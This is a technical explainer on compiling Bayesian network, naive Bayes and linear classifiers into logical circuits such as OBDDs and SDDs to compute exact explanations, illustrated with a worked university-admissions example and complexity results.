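# Which machine learning models can be compiled for exact explanation: Bayesian network classifiers, binarised neural networks and others

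## What it means to compile a classifier and explain it exactly

A classifier is a procedure that takes the description of a case, such as a loan application or a patient's test results, and assigns the case to a class: grant or refuse, ill or healthy. Most modern classifiers come from machine learning, in which a training algorithm sets their numerical parameters from past cases. A rejected applicant can seldom learn from those numbers why the answer was no. Explainable AI is the field that looks for ways to explain such decisions. Many of its methods estimate an explanation by running the classifier on a sample of similar cases and summarising the results.

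In a smaller body of work, much of it from Adnan Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers compute explanations exactly. They first translate the trained classifier into a logical circuit that gives the same decision on every possible input, then work only with the circuit. They call this translation compilation, after knowledge compilation, an older branch of AI. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011), a survey first published in 2002, describes the idea behind that branch, which is to do the slow reasoning once, in advance, so that many later questions can each be answered quickly. How well this works for a classifier depends on the kind of model, because the circuit stays small for some kinds and becomes unmanageably large for others.

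### A numerical classifier is also a logical function

The approach needs discrete features, meaning features with a limited number of values each. There are then finitely many possible inputs, or instances, and a trained classifier fixes a yes or a no for every one of them. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call this assignment the classifier's decision function. For a classifier that computes the probability of a class c and compares it with a threshold T, they define it as

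$$f(\mathbf{x}) = 1 \text{ if } \Pr(c \mid \mathbf{x}) \ge T, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Explanations depend only on f, so two classifiers with the same f have the same explanations, whether their answers come from probabilities, weights or hand-written rules. The class formula of a class is a logical formula that is true of exactly the instances in that class. A yes/no classifier needs only one formula, because the formula for "no" is the negation of the formula for "yes". A classifier with more classes needs one for each.

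Shih and colleagues illustrate this with an invented classifier for university admissions. It is a naive Bayes classifier, a probabilistic model that treats the features as independent of one another given the class. The prior probability that an applicant belongs in the "admit" class is 0.30, the threshold is 0.50, and the features have these probabilities:

| Feature | Probability in the "admit" class | Probability in the "reject" class |
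|---|---|---|
| W: has work experience | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| F: first application | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| E: passed the entrance exam | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| G: grades meet the expected average | 0.97 | 0.11 |

Take an applicant with all four. The "admit" side comes to 0.30 × 0.96 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.97, or about 0.0782, and the "reject" side to 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.11, or about 0.0002. Dividing the former by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.9971, well over the threshold. The same sum for all sixteen kinds of applicant gives the whole decision function:

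| | F and E | F, not E | E, not F | Neither F nor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and G | 0.9971 yes | 0.9890 yes | 0.9732 yes | 0.9057 yes |
| W, not G | 0.5642 yes | 0.2552 no | 0.1218 no | 0.0354 no |
| G, not W | 0.6105 yes | 0.2933 no | 0.1438 no | 0.0426 no |
| Neither W nor G | 0.0060 no | 0.0016 no | 0.0006 no | 0.0002 no |

Work experience together with good grades is always enough. An applicant with only one of the two gets in by passing the exam on a first application. Writing ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the class formula for admission is

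(W ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ F ∧ E) ∨ (F ∧ E ∧ G).

The grid contains no probabilities, yet it agrees with the naive Bayes classifier on every input. With four features, it is small enough to fill in by hand. Each further yes/no feature doubles its size, and fifty features would need more than a quadrillion cells, so a compilation algorithm has to produce a compact circuit without listing the instances. For naive Bayes, the algorithm merges partial instances that lead to the same decisions however the remaining features are set.

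### Reasons for a single decision

A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. For the admitted applicant with all four features, W ∧ G is one, because every cell in the top row of the grid is a yes. It is minimal because work experience alone can leave an applicant at 0.0354 and good grades alone at 0.0426. No other pair of her features works, since each of the remaining five allows at least one cell that is a no. Among the triples, W ∧ F ∧ E and F ∧ E ∧ G also guarantee admission, and the other two only add a superfluous feature to W ∧ G. She therefore has exactly three sufficient reasons. An applicant with work experience and a first application but no exam pass and poor grades has a single sufficient reason for his rejection, ¬E ∧ ¬G. Shih and colleagues introduced sufficient reasons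 as PI-explanations, after "prime implicant", the term in logic for a minimal conjunction that implies a formula. Other researchers call them abductive explanations.

The best-known sampling explainers are LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on instances near the one being explained, and Anchors, which looks for a set of feature values that very probably keeps the decision the same. Both treat the classifier as a black box, so they can scale further. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) points out that such explanations are approximate and carry no hard guarantee.

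Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. It is the weakest condition built from the instance's own feature values that still implies the decision. For the applicant with everything, it is WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG, which matches the class formula only because she has every feature. For an applicant who lacks only the exam, the complete reason is WG. Where features have more than two values, a refinement called the general reason is more informative.

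In Zhang and Darwiche's usage, a necessary reason is a minimal condition that the complete reason implies, and breaking it can change the decision. Our applicant has five: W ∨ F, W ∨ E, W ∨ G, F ∨ G and E ∨ G. Removing both her work experience and her first-applicant status breaks W ∨ F and drops her to 0.1438. The other four can be checked in the grid, where no single change loses her the place but five of the six possible pairs of changes do. The exception is F with E, which leaves her at 0.9057.

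In a yes/no classifier, necessary reasons correspond to contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features whose change can reverse the decision. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages*, recall the duality that ties them to sufficient reasons: a contrastive explanation contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason, and no proper subset of it does. That is how one can read the five pairs straight off WG, WFE and FEG. (Darwiche and Hirth's 2020 paper used "necessary reason" for something else, a sufficient reason that is the only one the decision has. In that older sense this applicant has none.)

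Shih and colleagues also defined minimum-cardinality explanations. For a positive decision, such an explanation keeps as few of the instance's positive features as possible without changing the decision, and makes the rest negative. The applicant with all four features positive keeps her positive decision when F and E both become negative, so her minimum-cardinality explanation is the instance with W and G positive and F and E negative. For a negative decision, the roles of positive and negative swap.

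The admissions classifier is monotone, meaning that gaining a positive feature never turns a yes into a no. Shih and colleagues proved that for monotone classifiers, minimum-cardinality explanations coincide with the shortest sufficient reasons. For other classifiers, the two can differ greatly. On a classifier that predicts the party of US representatives from sixteen votes, they found that one Republican's classification had a minimum-cardinality explanation of three yes-votes, while his shortest sufficient reasons had nine votes each. The three yes-votes describe one altered voting record that keeps the label, while each nine-vote reason guarantees the label for every record that shares those votes, which is a much stronger claim.

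Having every sufficient reason, not just one, matters for some uses. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it, and they prove that this happens exactly when every sufficient reason contains a protected feature. Suppose the university may not hold an earlier application against anyone, so F is protected. Our applicant's admission is then unbiased, because WG does not contain F. But F appears in her other two sufficient reasons, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that one such appearance is enough to show that the classifier makes a biased decision on some applicant. One example is an applicant with work experience, an exam pass and poor grades, whose probability is 0.5642 on a first application and 0.1218 on a repeat.

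A method that overlooks reasons can miss this, and Darwiche and Hirth showed that the 2018 algorithm for listing reasons sometimes leaves some out. For the classifier (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) and an instance with all three features positive, it may return X ∧ Z but not X ∧ Y. Their method computes the complete reason first and derives the rest from it.

### The circuits

All the circuits in this field are built from and-gates, or-gates, features and negated features. They differ in the restrictions on their gates. Each restriction makes some questions easy to answer but may require a larger circuit.

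An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a graph of tests on yes/no features. One starts at the top, follows the branch for the value of the feature there, and ends at a yes or a no. Every path tests the features in the same order. An ordered decision diagram (ODD) allows features with more than two values. For the admissions classifier, take the order W, G, F, E:

- Test W, then G on either branch.
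- If both are positive, the answer is yes. If both are negative, it is no.
- If exactly one is positive, test F and then E, and answer yes only if both are positive.

The two ways of having exactly one of W and G lead to the same test of F, so the diagram includes that test only once. It has five test nodes, while a full tree of tests would have fifteen. With the order W, F, E, G it would need six, and on larger functions the order can make a much bigger difference.

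The other types relax the OBDD's form. In a d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form), the inputs of each and-gate share no variables (decomposability), and at most one input of each or-gate is true at a time (determinism). An OBDD is a special case, since a test of X with branches μ and ν is the circuit (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν).

Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) sit between the two. They include OBDDs, but can branch on whole sub-formulas rather than single features. According to *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020), SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs, yet negating one still takes linear time (proportional to its size), and joining two by "and" or "or" takes polynomial time (growing no faster than some fixed power of their size).

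An OR-decomposable circuit places its rule on the other kind of gate: the inputs of each or-gate share no variables.

### Which questions each circuit makes easy

| Circuit | Count the instances in a class | Negate | Complete reason | One sufficient reason | Shortest sufficient reason | Shapley values, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBDD | linear | linear | linear | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
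| SDD | polynomial | linear | linear | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| d-DNNF | polynomial | open in Darwiche and Marquis | linear if each or-gate branches on one feature | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| OR-decomposable | #P-hard | linear, but the result is and-decomposable | linear | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |

(For an NP-hard problem nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time in the worst case. The #P-hard problems are the counting counterpart and at least as difficult.)

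The restrictions help, for example, when counting admissions. In the five-node diagram, a quarter of all applicants pass the test of F and E. When W is positive, the half with good grades pass outright and a quarter of the other half pass through F and E, which makes 5/8. When W is negative, the share is 1/8. The average is 3/8, which gives the six admissions out of sixteen in the grid, and the calculation visits each node only once. It would count some applicants twice if two inputs of an or-gate could be true together.

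Darwiche and Hirth's method computes the complete reason in linear time, using two passes over the circuit. The first pass adds a third input, μ ∧ ν, to each or-gate (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), without changing any decision. The second replaces every literal (feature or negated feature) that the instance does not have with "false". For the five-node diagram and the applicant with everything, the method returns her complete reason, W ∧ (G ∨ (F ∧ E)) ∨ (G ∧ F ∧ E). Without the added inputs, replacing ¬W and ¬G with "false" would leave only W ∧ G and lose the two other reasons.

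An or-decomposable circuit does not need the extra inputs. When the parts of an "or" share no variables, a set of feature values can guarantee that the "or" is true only by guaranteeing that one of its parts is true. Such a circuit is easy to get by negating an and-decomposable circuit for the opposite class, since negation swaps and-gates and or-gates. This is why SDDs are marked "linear" in the complete-reason column. The method is not known to work for d-DNNFs in general, because Darwiche and Marquis could not settle whether they allow fast negation.

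To find one sufficient reason, Huang and colleagues start with all the instance's feature values and go through them one at a time, dropping each value if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. On a d-DNNF, each check takes polynomial time. For our applicant, trying to drop W first leaves FEG, while trying to drop F first leaves WG. The procedure always ends with a reason from which no other value can be dropped, but it may not be the shortest one.

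Shapley values ask a different kind of question: how much each feature contributed. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players, and the version for classifiers is the SHAP score. Let φ(S) be the probability of a yes when the features in S keep the applicant's values and chance sets the others. With X the set of all features, the score of feature x is

$$\sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{x\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\bigl(\phi(S \cup \{x\}) - \phi(S)\bigr),$$

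the average change that x makes over all orders in which one could reveal the features. If every feature is positive with probability one half, the applicant with everything gets 0.198 each for W and G and 0.115 each for F and E. The four scores add up to 0.625, the gap between her certain yes and the average of 0.375.

The formula sums over exponentially many sets. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proved that the scores can still be computed exactly in polynomial time on deterministic and decomposable circuits, and that the problem is #P-hard if either property is missing. The polynomial-time algorithm assumes that the features are independent, so its scores are exact only for the assumed distribution. The admissions classifier's own probabilities violate this assumption, because work experience and good grades are both common in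 the "admit" class and rare in the other, which makes them positively correlated across all applicants.

### What stays hard on a finished circuit

An instance can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. For example, suppose a classifier over n pairs of features returns yes when every pair has at least one positive feature. Its OBDD grows linearly with n, but an instance with every feature positive has 2ⁿ sufficient reasons, one for each way of picking one feature from every pair. With thirty pairs, that is over a billion reasons, which are impractical to list and too many for a person to read. The complete reason stays as small as the circuit, so one can still use it to check for bias or for a feature that every sufficient reason contains.

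The difficulty of finding the shortest sufficient reason has a different source. Huang and colleagues cite several NP-hardness proofs by Barceló and others for smallest explanations, and a short construction shows that the problem is NP-hard even for OBDDs. Given any collection of sets, one can build an OBDD that first reads one on/off switch per set. At the first switch that is on, it outputs yes only if some element of that set is present; if all the switches are off, it outputs yes. For the instance with every switch off and every element present, the shortest sufficient reason is exactly as long as the smallest group of elements that includes a member of every set, and finding that group is a standard NP-hard problem. Monotone classifiers are the exception, because Shih and colleagues compute minimum-cardinality explanations on an OBDD in linear time, and for a monotone classifier those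 give the shortest sufficient reasons.

The running times in the table also exclude the time needed to build the circuit, which is an NP-hard task for naive Bayes classifiers. For this reason, *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) argues that compilation is less likely to scale than direct algorithms if the goal is only to find a few explanations. This seems right for one applicant with one question. The objection is much weaker when thousands of decisions by the same model need explaining, or when a question concerns all the model's decisions at once, as counting does.

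## Naive Bayes: merging partial instances that behave alike

*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012; first appeared in 2003) introduced an algorithm that turns any naive Bayes classifier with a yes/no class into an ordered decision diagram. The algorithm takes the features in a fixed order and branches on every value, as in a full decision tree. The diagram stays much smaller than the tree because the algorithm joins unfinished branches that would go on to make the same decisions, which it can test for with little computation.

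### A running total of evidence

The test works with log-odds. The odds of admission are the probability of "admit" divided by the probability of "reject", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and higher probabilities have positive log-odds. In a naive Bayes classifier, each observed feature value e multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Chan and Darwiche call this amount the weight of evidence:

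$$w_e = \ln \frac{\Pr(e \mid c)}{\Pr(e \mid \bar c)}$$

Here c is the "yes" class and c̄ the "no" class. The log-odds of a complete instance are the prior log-odds plus one weight for each of its n features:

$$\ln O(c \mid e_1, \dots, e_n) = \ln O(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{e_i}$$

The classifier answers yes if this total reaches ρ, the log-odds of the threshold T.

In the admissions classifier, the prior of 0.30 becomes ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847 and the threshold of 0.50 becomes ρ = 0. Work experience has probability 0.96 in one class and 0.10 in the other, so having it adds ln 9.6 = 2.262. Lacking it adds ln(0.04/0.90) = −3.114. The full set of weights is:

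| Feature | Weight if yes | Weight if no |
|---|---|---|
| W: work experience | 2.262 | −3.114 |
| F: first application | 1.253 | −0.981 |
| E: passed the exam | 0.981 | −0.348 |
| G: good grades | 2.177 | −3.390 |

The applicant with everything has a total of 5.825, which is the log-odds of her 0.9971. (Totals here come from unrounded weights, so the last digit can differ from a sum of the rounded ones.)

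### When two branches can share a node

After the algorithm reads the first k features, their values form a partial instance, which affects the final decision only through its running total v. The remaining n − k features, with the same weights, form another naive Bayes classifier whose prior log-odds is v. Two partial instances over the same k features therefore leave classifiers that differ only in their prior log-odds.

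Now imagine raising the prior of such a classifier little by little. All the totals rise together, and the remaining instances turn from no to yes one after another as their totals reach ρ. Nothing changes between one switch and the next. The range of priors between two neighbouring switches is an equivalence interval. If α is the lowest total among the instances that get a yes and β is the highest among those that get a no, the interval is

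$$[\,v + \rho - \alpha,\; v + \rho - \beta\,).$$

Chan and Darwiche proved that two classifiers differing only in their priors have the same decision function exactly when both priors lie in the same equivalence interval.

Finding α and β directly would mean going through all the remaining instances, so the algorithm computes the intervals from the sinks upward instead. The yes-sink has the interval [ρ, ∞) and the no-sink has (−∞, ρ). At any other node, a prior x belongs to the interval if, for every value e of the tested feature, x + w_e belongs to the interval of the child to which e leads:

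$$I(\text{node}) = \bigcap_{e} \{\, x : x + w_e \in I(\text{child}_e) \,\}$$

The algorithm keeps a cache of finished nodes for each depth, indexed by interval. When it reaches a partial instance with total v, it searches the cache for that depth for a node whose interval contains v. If it finds one, it links the branch to that node and stops exploring the branch. Otherwise it creates a node, builds the children in the same way, intersects their shifted intervals and stores the result. This saves work because the lookup uses only v, so the algorithm can skip a branch without computing the decisions below it.

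Shih and colleagues describe a simpler variant that adds one feature to all branches at once, then merges equivalent branches. It has the same worst-case bounds but may be slower in practice. According to Zhang and Darwiche, a later compiler for general Bayesian networks also reuses circuits by testing whether partial instances leave equivalent classifiers.

### Compiling the admissions classifier

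Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022), in *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations*, draw the diagram of the admissions classifier in the order W, F, E, G. With that order, only the grades are unread after three tests. A node that tests G and leads to different sinks must satisfy x + 2.177 ≥ 0 and x − 3.390 < 0, so its interval is [−2.177, 3.390). Below this interval even good grades cannot help, and above it bad grades do no harm. The eight partial instances over W, F and E fall out as follows:

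| W | F | E | Log-odds so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 3.648 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 2.319 | depends on G |
| yes | no | yes | 1.414 | depends on G |
| yes | no | no | 0.085 | depends on G |
| no | yes | yes | −1.727 | depends on G |
| no | yes | no | −3.056 | no |
| no | no | yes | −3.961 | no |
| no | no | no | −5.290 | no |

Four different applicants reach the same node. One has experience, is applying for the first time and failed the exam, and her probability of admission so far is about 0.91. Another has no experience, is also applying for the first time and passed the exam, and his probability is about 0.15. They share a node because both would be admitted with good grades and rejected with poor ones.

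One level up, the nodes test E. After experience and a first application, passing the exam must lead to a certain yes and failing it to the G node. This requires x + 0.981 ≥ 3.390 and −2.177 ≤ x − 0.348 < 3.390, which gives the interval [2.409, 3.738). The same calculation for every node gives:

| Node | Partial instance that creates it | Its log-odds | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | none | −0.847 | [−1.105, 0.032) |
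| F | W | 1.414 | [1.156, 2.486) |
| F | ¬W | −3.961 | [−4.410, −3.081) |
| E | W, F | 2.667 | [2.409, 3.738) |
| E | W, ¬F | 0.434 | [−1.829, 2.409) |
| E | ¬W, F | −2.708 | [−3.158, −1.829) |
| E | ¬W, ¬F | −4.942 | (−∞, −3.158) |
| G | W, F, E | 3.648 | [3.390, ∞) |
| G | W, F, ¬E | 2.319 | [−2.177, 3.390) |
| G | ¬W, F, ¬E | −3.056 | (−∞, −2.177) |

Four of these ten nodes are superfluous because both their branches lead to the same place. They are the G nodes with a settled answer, the E node after W and ¬F (it goes to the G node either way), and the E node after ¬W and ¬F. Deleting them leaves six:

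- Test W, then F on either branch.
- With experience and a first application, test E. A pass means yes, and a failure leads to G.
- With experience but an earlier application, go straight to G.
- Without experience but on a first application, test E. A pass leads to G, and a failure means no.
- With neither, the answer is no.
- At G, good grades mean yes and poor grades mean no.

### How large the diagram can get

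The bound on the diagram's size comes from counting the nodes at depth k in two ways. If every feature has at most b values, there are at most bᵏ partial instances over the first k features, so there can be no more than bᵏ nodes. There are also at most bⁿ⁻ᵏ ways to complete a partial instance. Since raising the prior turns these completions from no to yes one at a time, it can produce at most bⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 different decision functions, and the cache never stores two nodes with the same function at the same depth. The total is therefore at most

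$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \min\{\, b^{k},\; b^{\,n-k} + 1 \,\}.$$

The number of prefixes grows with k while the number of distinct remainders shrinks, and the two are equal at about k = n/2. The terms decrease geometrically on either side of that point, so their sum is O(b^(n/2)). Binary search in a sorted cache takes time proportional to n at worst, so Chan and Darwiche obtain a running time of O(n·b^(n/2)).

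For the admissions classifier, the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 12, which matches the ten nodes and two sinks before the deletions. With fifty yes/no features, the sum is about 100 million, compared with more than a quadrillion instances. Chan and Darwiche put the practical limit at roughly this size, based on the bound alone.

No much better guarantee holds for every classifier. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, cite a lower bound by Takenaga and colleagues that rules out exact OBDDs of polynomial size for naive Bayes in general. As *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) points out, any exact compiler into OBDDs must therefore take exponential time in the worst case, although weights with few digits allow smaller diagrams.

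Chubarian and Turán remove the obstacle by giving up exactness. For any ε > 0, they can build an OBDD that disagrees with the classifier with probability at most ε on inputs drawn from the classifier's distribution. Its size is polynomial in the number of features, the number of digits in the probabilities, and 1/ε. However, a sufficient reason read off such a diagram guarantees only the diagram's decision, which occasionally differs from the classifier's.

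### Sizes in practice

Chan and Darwiche generated 100 random classifiers with yes/no features at each of five sizes. They compiled them in random feature orders and in two sorted ones. The sorting went by the gap between a feature's two weights, which measures how strongly the feature can move the total. The average numbers of nodes were:

| Features | Instances | Bound | Random order | Strongest feature first | Weakest feature first |
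|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 64 | 56 | 51 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 518 | 347 | 270 | 263 |
| 20 | about 10⁶ | 3,080 | 2,032 | 1,541 | 1,531 |
| 25 | about 3 × 10⁷ | 16,395 | 11,968 | 8,753 | 8,740 |
| 30 | about 10⁹ | 98,317 | 66,160 | 50,116 | 50,100 |

Random orders give about two-thirds of the bound, and sorted orders give about half, whether the strongest or the weakest features come first. Sorting probably helps because strong features placed first settle many cases early, while weak features placed first keep the totals close together, so that they tend to fall in the same intervals. In the admissions classifier, both sorted orders need five nodes after the deletions instead of six.

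A good order does not slow the growth, though. From 20 to 30 features, the weakest-first diagrams grow 33-fold and the bound grows 32-fold. The synthetic classifiers of Boumazouza and colleagues are similar in size, averaging 370 nodes at 16 features, 1,020 at 20 and 8,626 at 25.

Boumazouza and colleagues also undid the merging by rewriting each diagram as a list of clauses, one for every path that ends in a no. At 25 features, the 8,626 nodes became 684,847 clauses, and the conversion took nearly four days.

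Real data gave Chan and Darwiche much smaller diagrams relative to the bound. They trained classifiers on datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection, and kept the smallest diagram from 100 random orders and the two sorted ones:

| Dataset | Features | Instances | Bound | Smallest diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 247 | 58 |
| votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
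| spect | 22 | about 4 × 10⁶ | 6,153 | 609 |
| breast-cancer-w | 9 | about 10⁹ | 21,117 | 4,405 |
| hepatitis | 19 | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | 46,794 | 9,644 |
| kr-vs-kp | 36 | about 10¹¹ | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| mushroom | 22 | about 10¹⁴ | about 10⁸ | 43,638 |

A diagram of about 60,000 nodes took under five seconds to build on 2003 hardware. For a given classifier, the worst order produced a diagram at most about twice as large as the best order did. Deleting superfluous nodes removed four out of ten in the admissions example but less than 5% in most cases, so the published algorithm skips that step.

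The mushroom classifier has a thousand times as many instances as kr-vs-kp, a chess endgame dataset, yet its diagram is smaller. Chan and Darwiche attribute results like this to the many probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 in the trained classifiers. A feature value that never occurs in one of the classes has an infinite weight, so it normally settles the decision regardless of the remaining features. The result is therefore partly due to how they trained the classifiers. Practitioners commonly replace such zeros with small positive probabilities, and a mushroom classifier trained that way could need a considerably larger diagram.

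A later test on 37 public datasets was less encouraging. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) trained a naive Bayes classifier on each dataset and ran a newer compiler from Darwiche's group on the results. Within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, it finished 9 of the 37, taking between 1 and 4,300 seconds each. The conditions differed from those of 2003 because this compiler produces SDDs and accepts only yes/no features, so a feature with ten values had to become ten separate features. Still, the failures are a reason not to treat the UCI table as typical. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid compilation by using a direct algorithm that finds a shortest sufficient reason in little more than linear time.

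### The votes classifier

Shih and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of US representatives. It is right in 91.0% of cases and labels 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records Republican. Its OBDD has 630 nodes. The votes diagram of 2003 has 396, but it belongs to a separately trained classifier, so the two sizes can't be used to compare the compilers.

The Republican whose shortest sufficient reasons have nine votes each had voted yes seven times and no nine times. Shih and colleagues found 30 sufficient reasons for his label, two of them of that length. One of these two consists of four yes-votes, on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under the Superfund law and a crime bill, and five no-votes:

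- adoption of the budget resolution
- a ban on anti-satellite tests
- aid to the Nicaraguan Contras
- the MX missile
- duty-free exports

This reason covers 128 possible records, since the other seven votes can go either way.

He also has five minimum-cardinality explanations. One of them, yes-votes on physicians' fees, El Salvador and crime, was the most common when Shih and colleagues computed such explanations for all 32,256 Republican records. The classifier has picked up a real pattern, since these were the three issues on which the fewest Republicans in the data had voted no.

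Over all possible records and both parties, Shih and colleagues counted 506 sufficient reasons:

| Votes in the reason | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

They found no short list of votes that determines anyone's party. To list the reasons for one record, they built a second diagram with three branches per vote, for yes, no and "either". This took 0.02 seconds per record on the votes data, and the second diagram had 139 nodes on average. The true counts may exceed 30 and 506, because the 2018 listing method can miss reasons.

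### Comparing classifiers and moving their parameters

A compiled classifier can also be used to answer questions about its behaviour across all instances. If two diagrams have the same feature order, checking whether they represent the same decision function takes time proportional to their combined size. If they differ, building a diagram of the instances on which they disagree and counting those instances takes time proportional to the product of the two sizes.

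Chan and Darwiche suggest using the check to find out whether rounding the probabilities, or adding more training data, would alter any decision. It can also show that an additional medical test is pointless because no result could change the diagnosis. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) uses the same kind of diagram to verify classifiers for medical diagnosis and educational assessment. One property worth verifying is monotonicity. Shih and colleagues note that it is hard to establish from a Bayesian network but takes only quadratic time to verify on an OBDD.

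The equivalence intervals are still useful after compilation, because the interval at the root contains every prior that leaves all decisions unchanged. For the admissions classifier, this interval is [−1.105, 0.032) in log-odds, so the prior of 0.30 could be anything from 0.249 to just under 0.508. At 0.24, the applicant with experience, a first application, an exam pass and poor grades is no longer admitted, and the other fifteen decisions stay the same.

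The intervals one level down do the same for the feature tested first. Subtracting the prior log-odds from them shows that the weight of having work experience can lie anywhere in [2.004, 3.333) and the weight of lacking it anywhere in [−3.563, −2.234). In the original table, the share of the "reject" class with work experience is 0.10, but it could be anywhere between 0.035 and 0.129. A feature gets its own intervals only when it comes first in the order, so covering all n features takes n compilations.

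Chan and Darwiche give the example of a classifier that combines three pregnancy tests and reports a pregnancy when its probability is at least 0.90. The prior probability of pregnancy is 0.87, but any value between 0.684 and 0.970 would give the same diagnosis for each of the eight possible combinations of test results. A better urine test that cut false negatives from 27% to 10% and false positives from 10.7% to 5% would not change any of these diagnoses.

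These ranges hold for all instances at once, but only while the other parameters stay fixed. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) let all the parameters move together and measure how large a disturbance has to be before the prediction for a single instance can change. This requires no diagram because the worst case is easy to identify. The probabilities of the observed values go down in the predicted class and up in the rival class. In their experiments, predictions that withstood larger disturbances tended to be correct more often.

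## Linear classifiers and single neurons: how weight precision sets the size

The naive Bayes compiler uses the probabilities only to compute the weights of evidence, so it would also work for any other model that adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression and a single neuron with a step activation are two common examples.

### Three models, one kind of function

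Write 1 for a positive feature and 0 for a negative one. A linear classifier answers yes when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \ge T.$$

To put naive Bayes in this form, give each feature the difference between its two weights of evidence, and move everything else into the threshold. For work experience, the difference is 2.262 − (−3.114), or about 5.38. The whole admissions classifier becomes

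5.38W + 2.23F + 1.33E + 5.57G ≥ 8.68.

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum z and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability rises with z, so it reaches a cut-off exactly when z reaches the log-odds of that cut-off. A neuron with a step activation outputs 1 when its weighted sum plus a constant, the bias, is at least 0, so its threshold is minus the bias. The three models differ in how training sets the weights, but Shi and colleagues point out that Chan and Darwiche's algorithm compiles all of them. The algorithm's worst-case bound, exponential in half the number of features, also applies to all three.

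Very different weights can define the same function. The rule 2W + F + E + 2G ≥ 4 makes the same sixteen admission decisions as the one above. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 and 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007, which accept the same inputs. For a fixed feature order, each function has only one smallest OBDD, so both constraints compile to the same diagram.

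### Why compiling is NP-hard

Shih and colleagues prove the hardness by reduction from number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers splits into two groups with equal sums. Given integers a₁, …, aₙ, they construct a naive Bayes classifier with a prior of one half. Feature i adds aᵢ to the log-odds if it is positive and subtracts aᵢ if it is negative. Each instance therefore splits the integers into those with positive features and those with negative features, and its log-odds are the first group's sum minus the second's.

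Reversing every feature of an instance changes the sign of its log-odds, so each instance can be paired with its reversal. If no equal split exists, each pair has one member above zero and one below, and the classifier accepts exactly half of all instances. An equal split puts both members of its pair at zero. With a threshold of one half, the classifier accepts both, so it accepts more than half of all instances. (Shih and colleagues use a strict threshold, which rejects both, so their classifier accepts fewer than half.) The list 1, 2, 3 has an equal split, since 1 + 2 = 3, and its classifier accepts five of the eight instances. The list 1, 2, 4 has none, and its classifier accepts four.

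Counting the accepted instances takes linear time on an OBDD. A polynomial-time compiler would therefore solve number partitioning, an NP-complete problem, in polynomial time. The argument relies only on counting, so it also applies to SDDs and d-DNNFs.

The obstacle to using OBDDs is the size of the diagram, not the difficulty of finding it. Abío and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the smallest OBDD for a given variable order in time polynomial in that OBDD's size.

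### Small whole numbers

Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers are large. When they are small, one can go through the list and record every sum that some subset reaches. The number of recorded sums is at most the sum of the whole list plus one.

Compilation becomes easy in the same way. Suppose that the weights and the threshold are integers, and let W be the sum of their absolute values:

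$$W = |T| + \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Shi and colleagues show that the classifier then has an OBDD with O(nW) nodes, which takes O(nW) time to build. They present this as a known result and include a construction that uses a table with one row per feature and one column per possible running total. The total starts at −T. From the cell for feature i and total j, the branch for 1 leads to total j + wᵢ in the next row, and the branch for 0 leads to total j in the next row. After the last feature, the classifier outputs yes if the total is at least 0. (Their appendix gives the starting total as T, but the update rule only works with −T.) Totals always lie between −W and W, so no row needs more than 2W + 1 cells.

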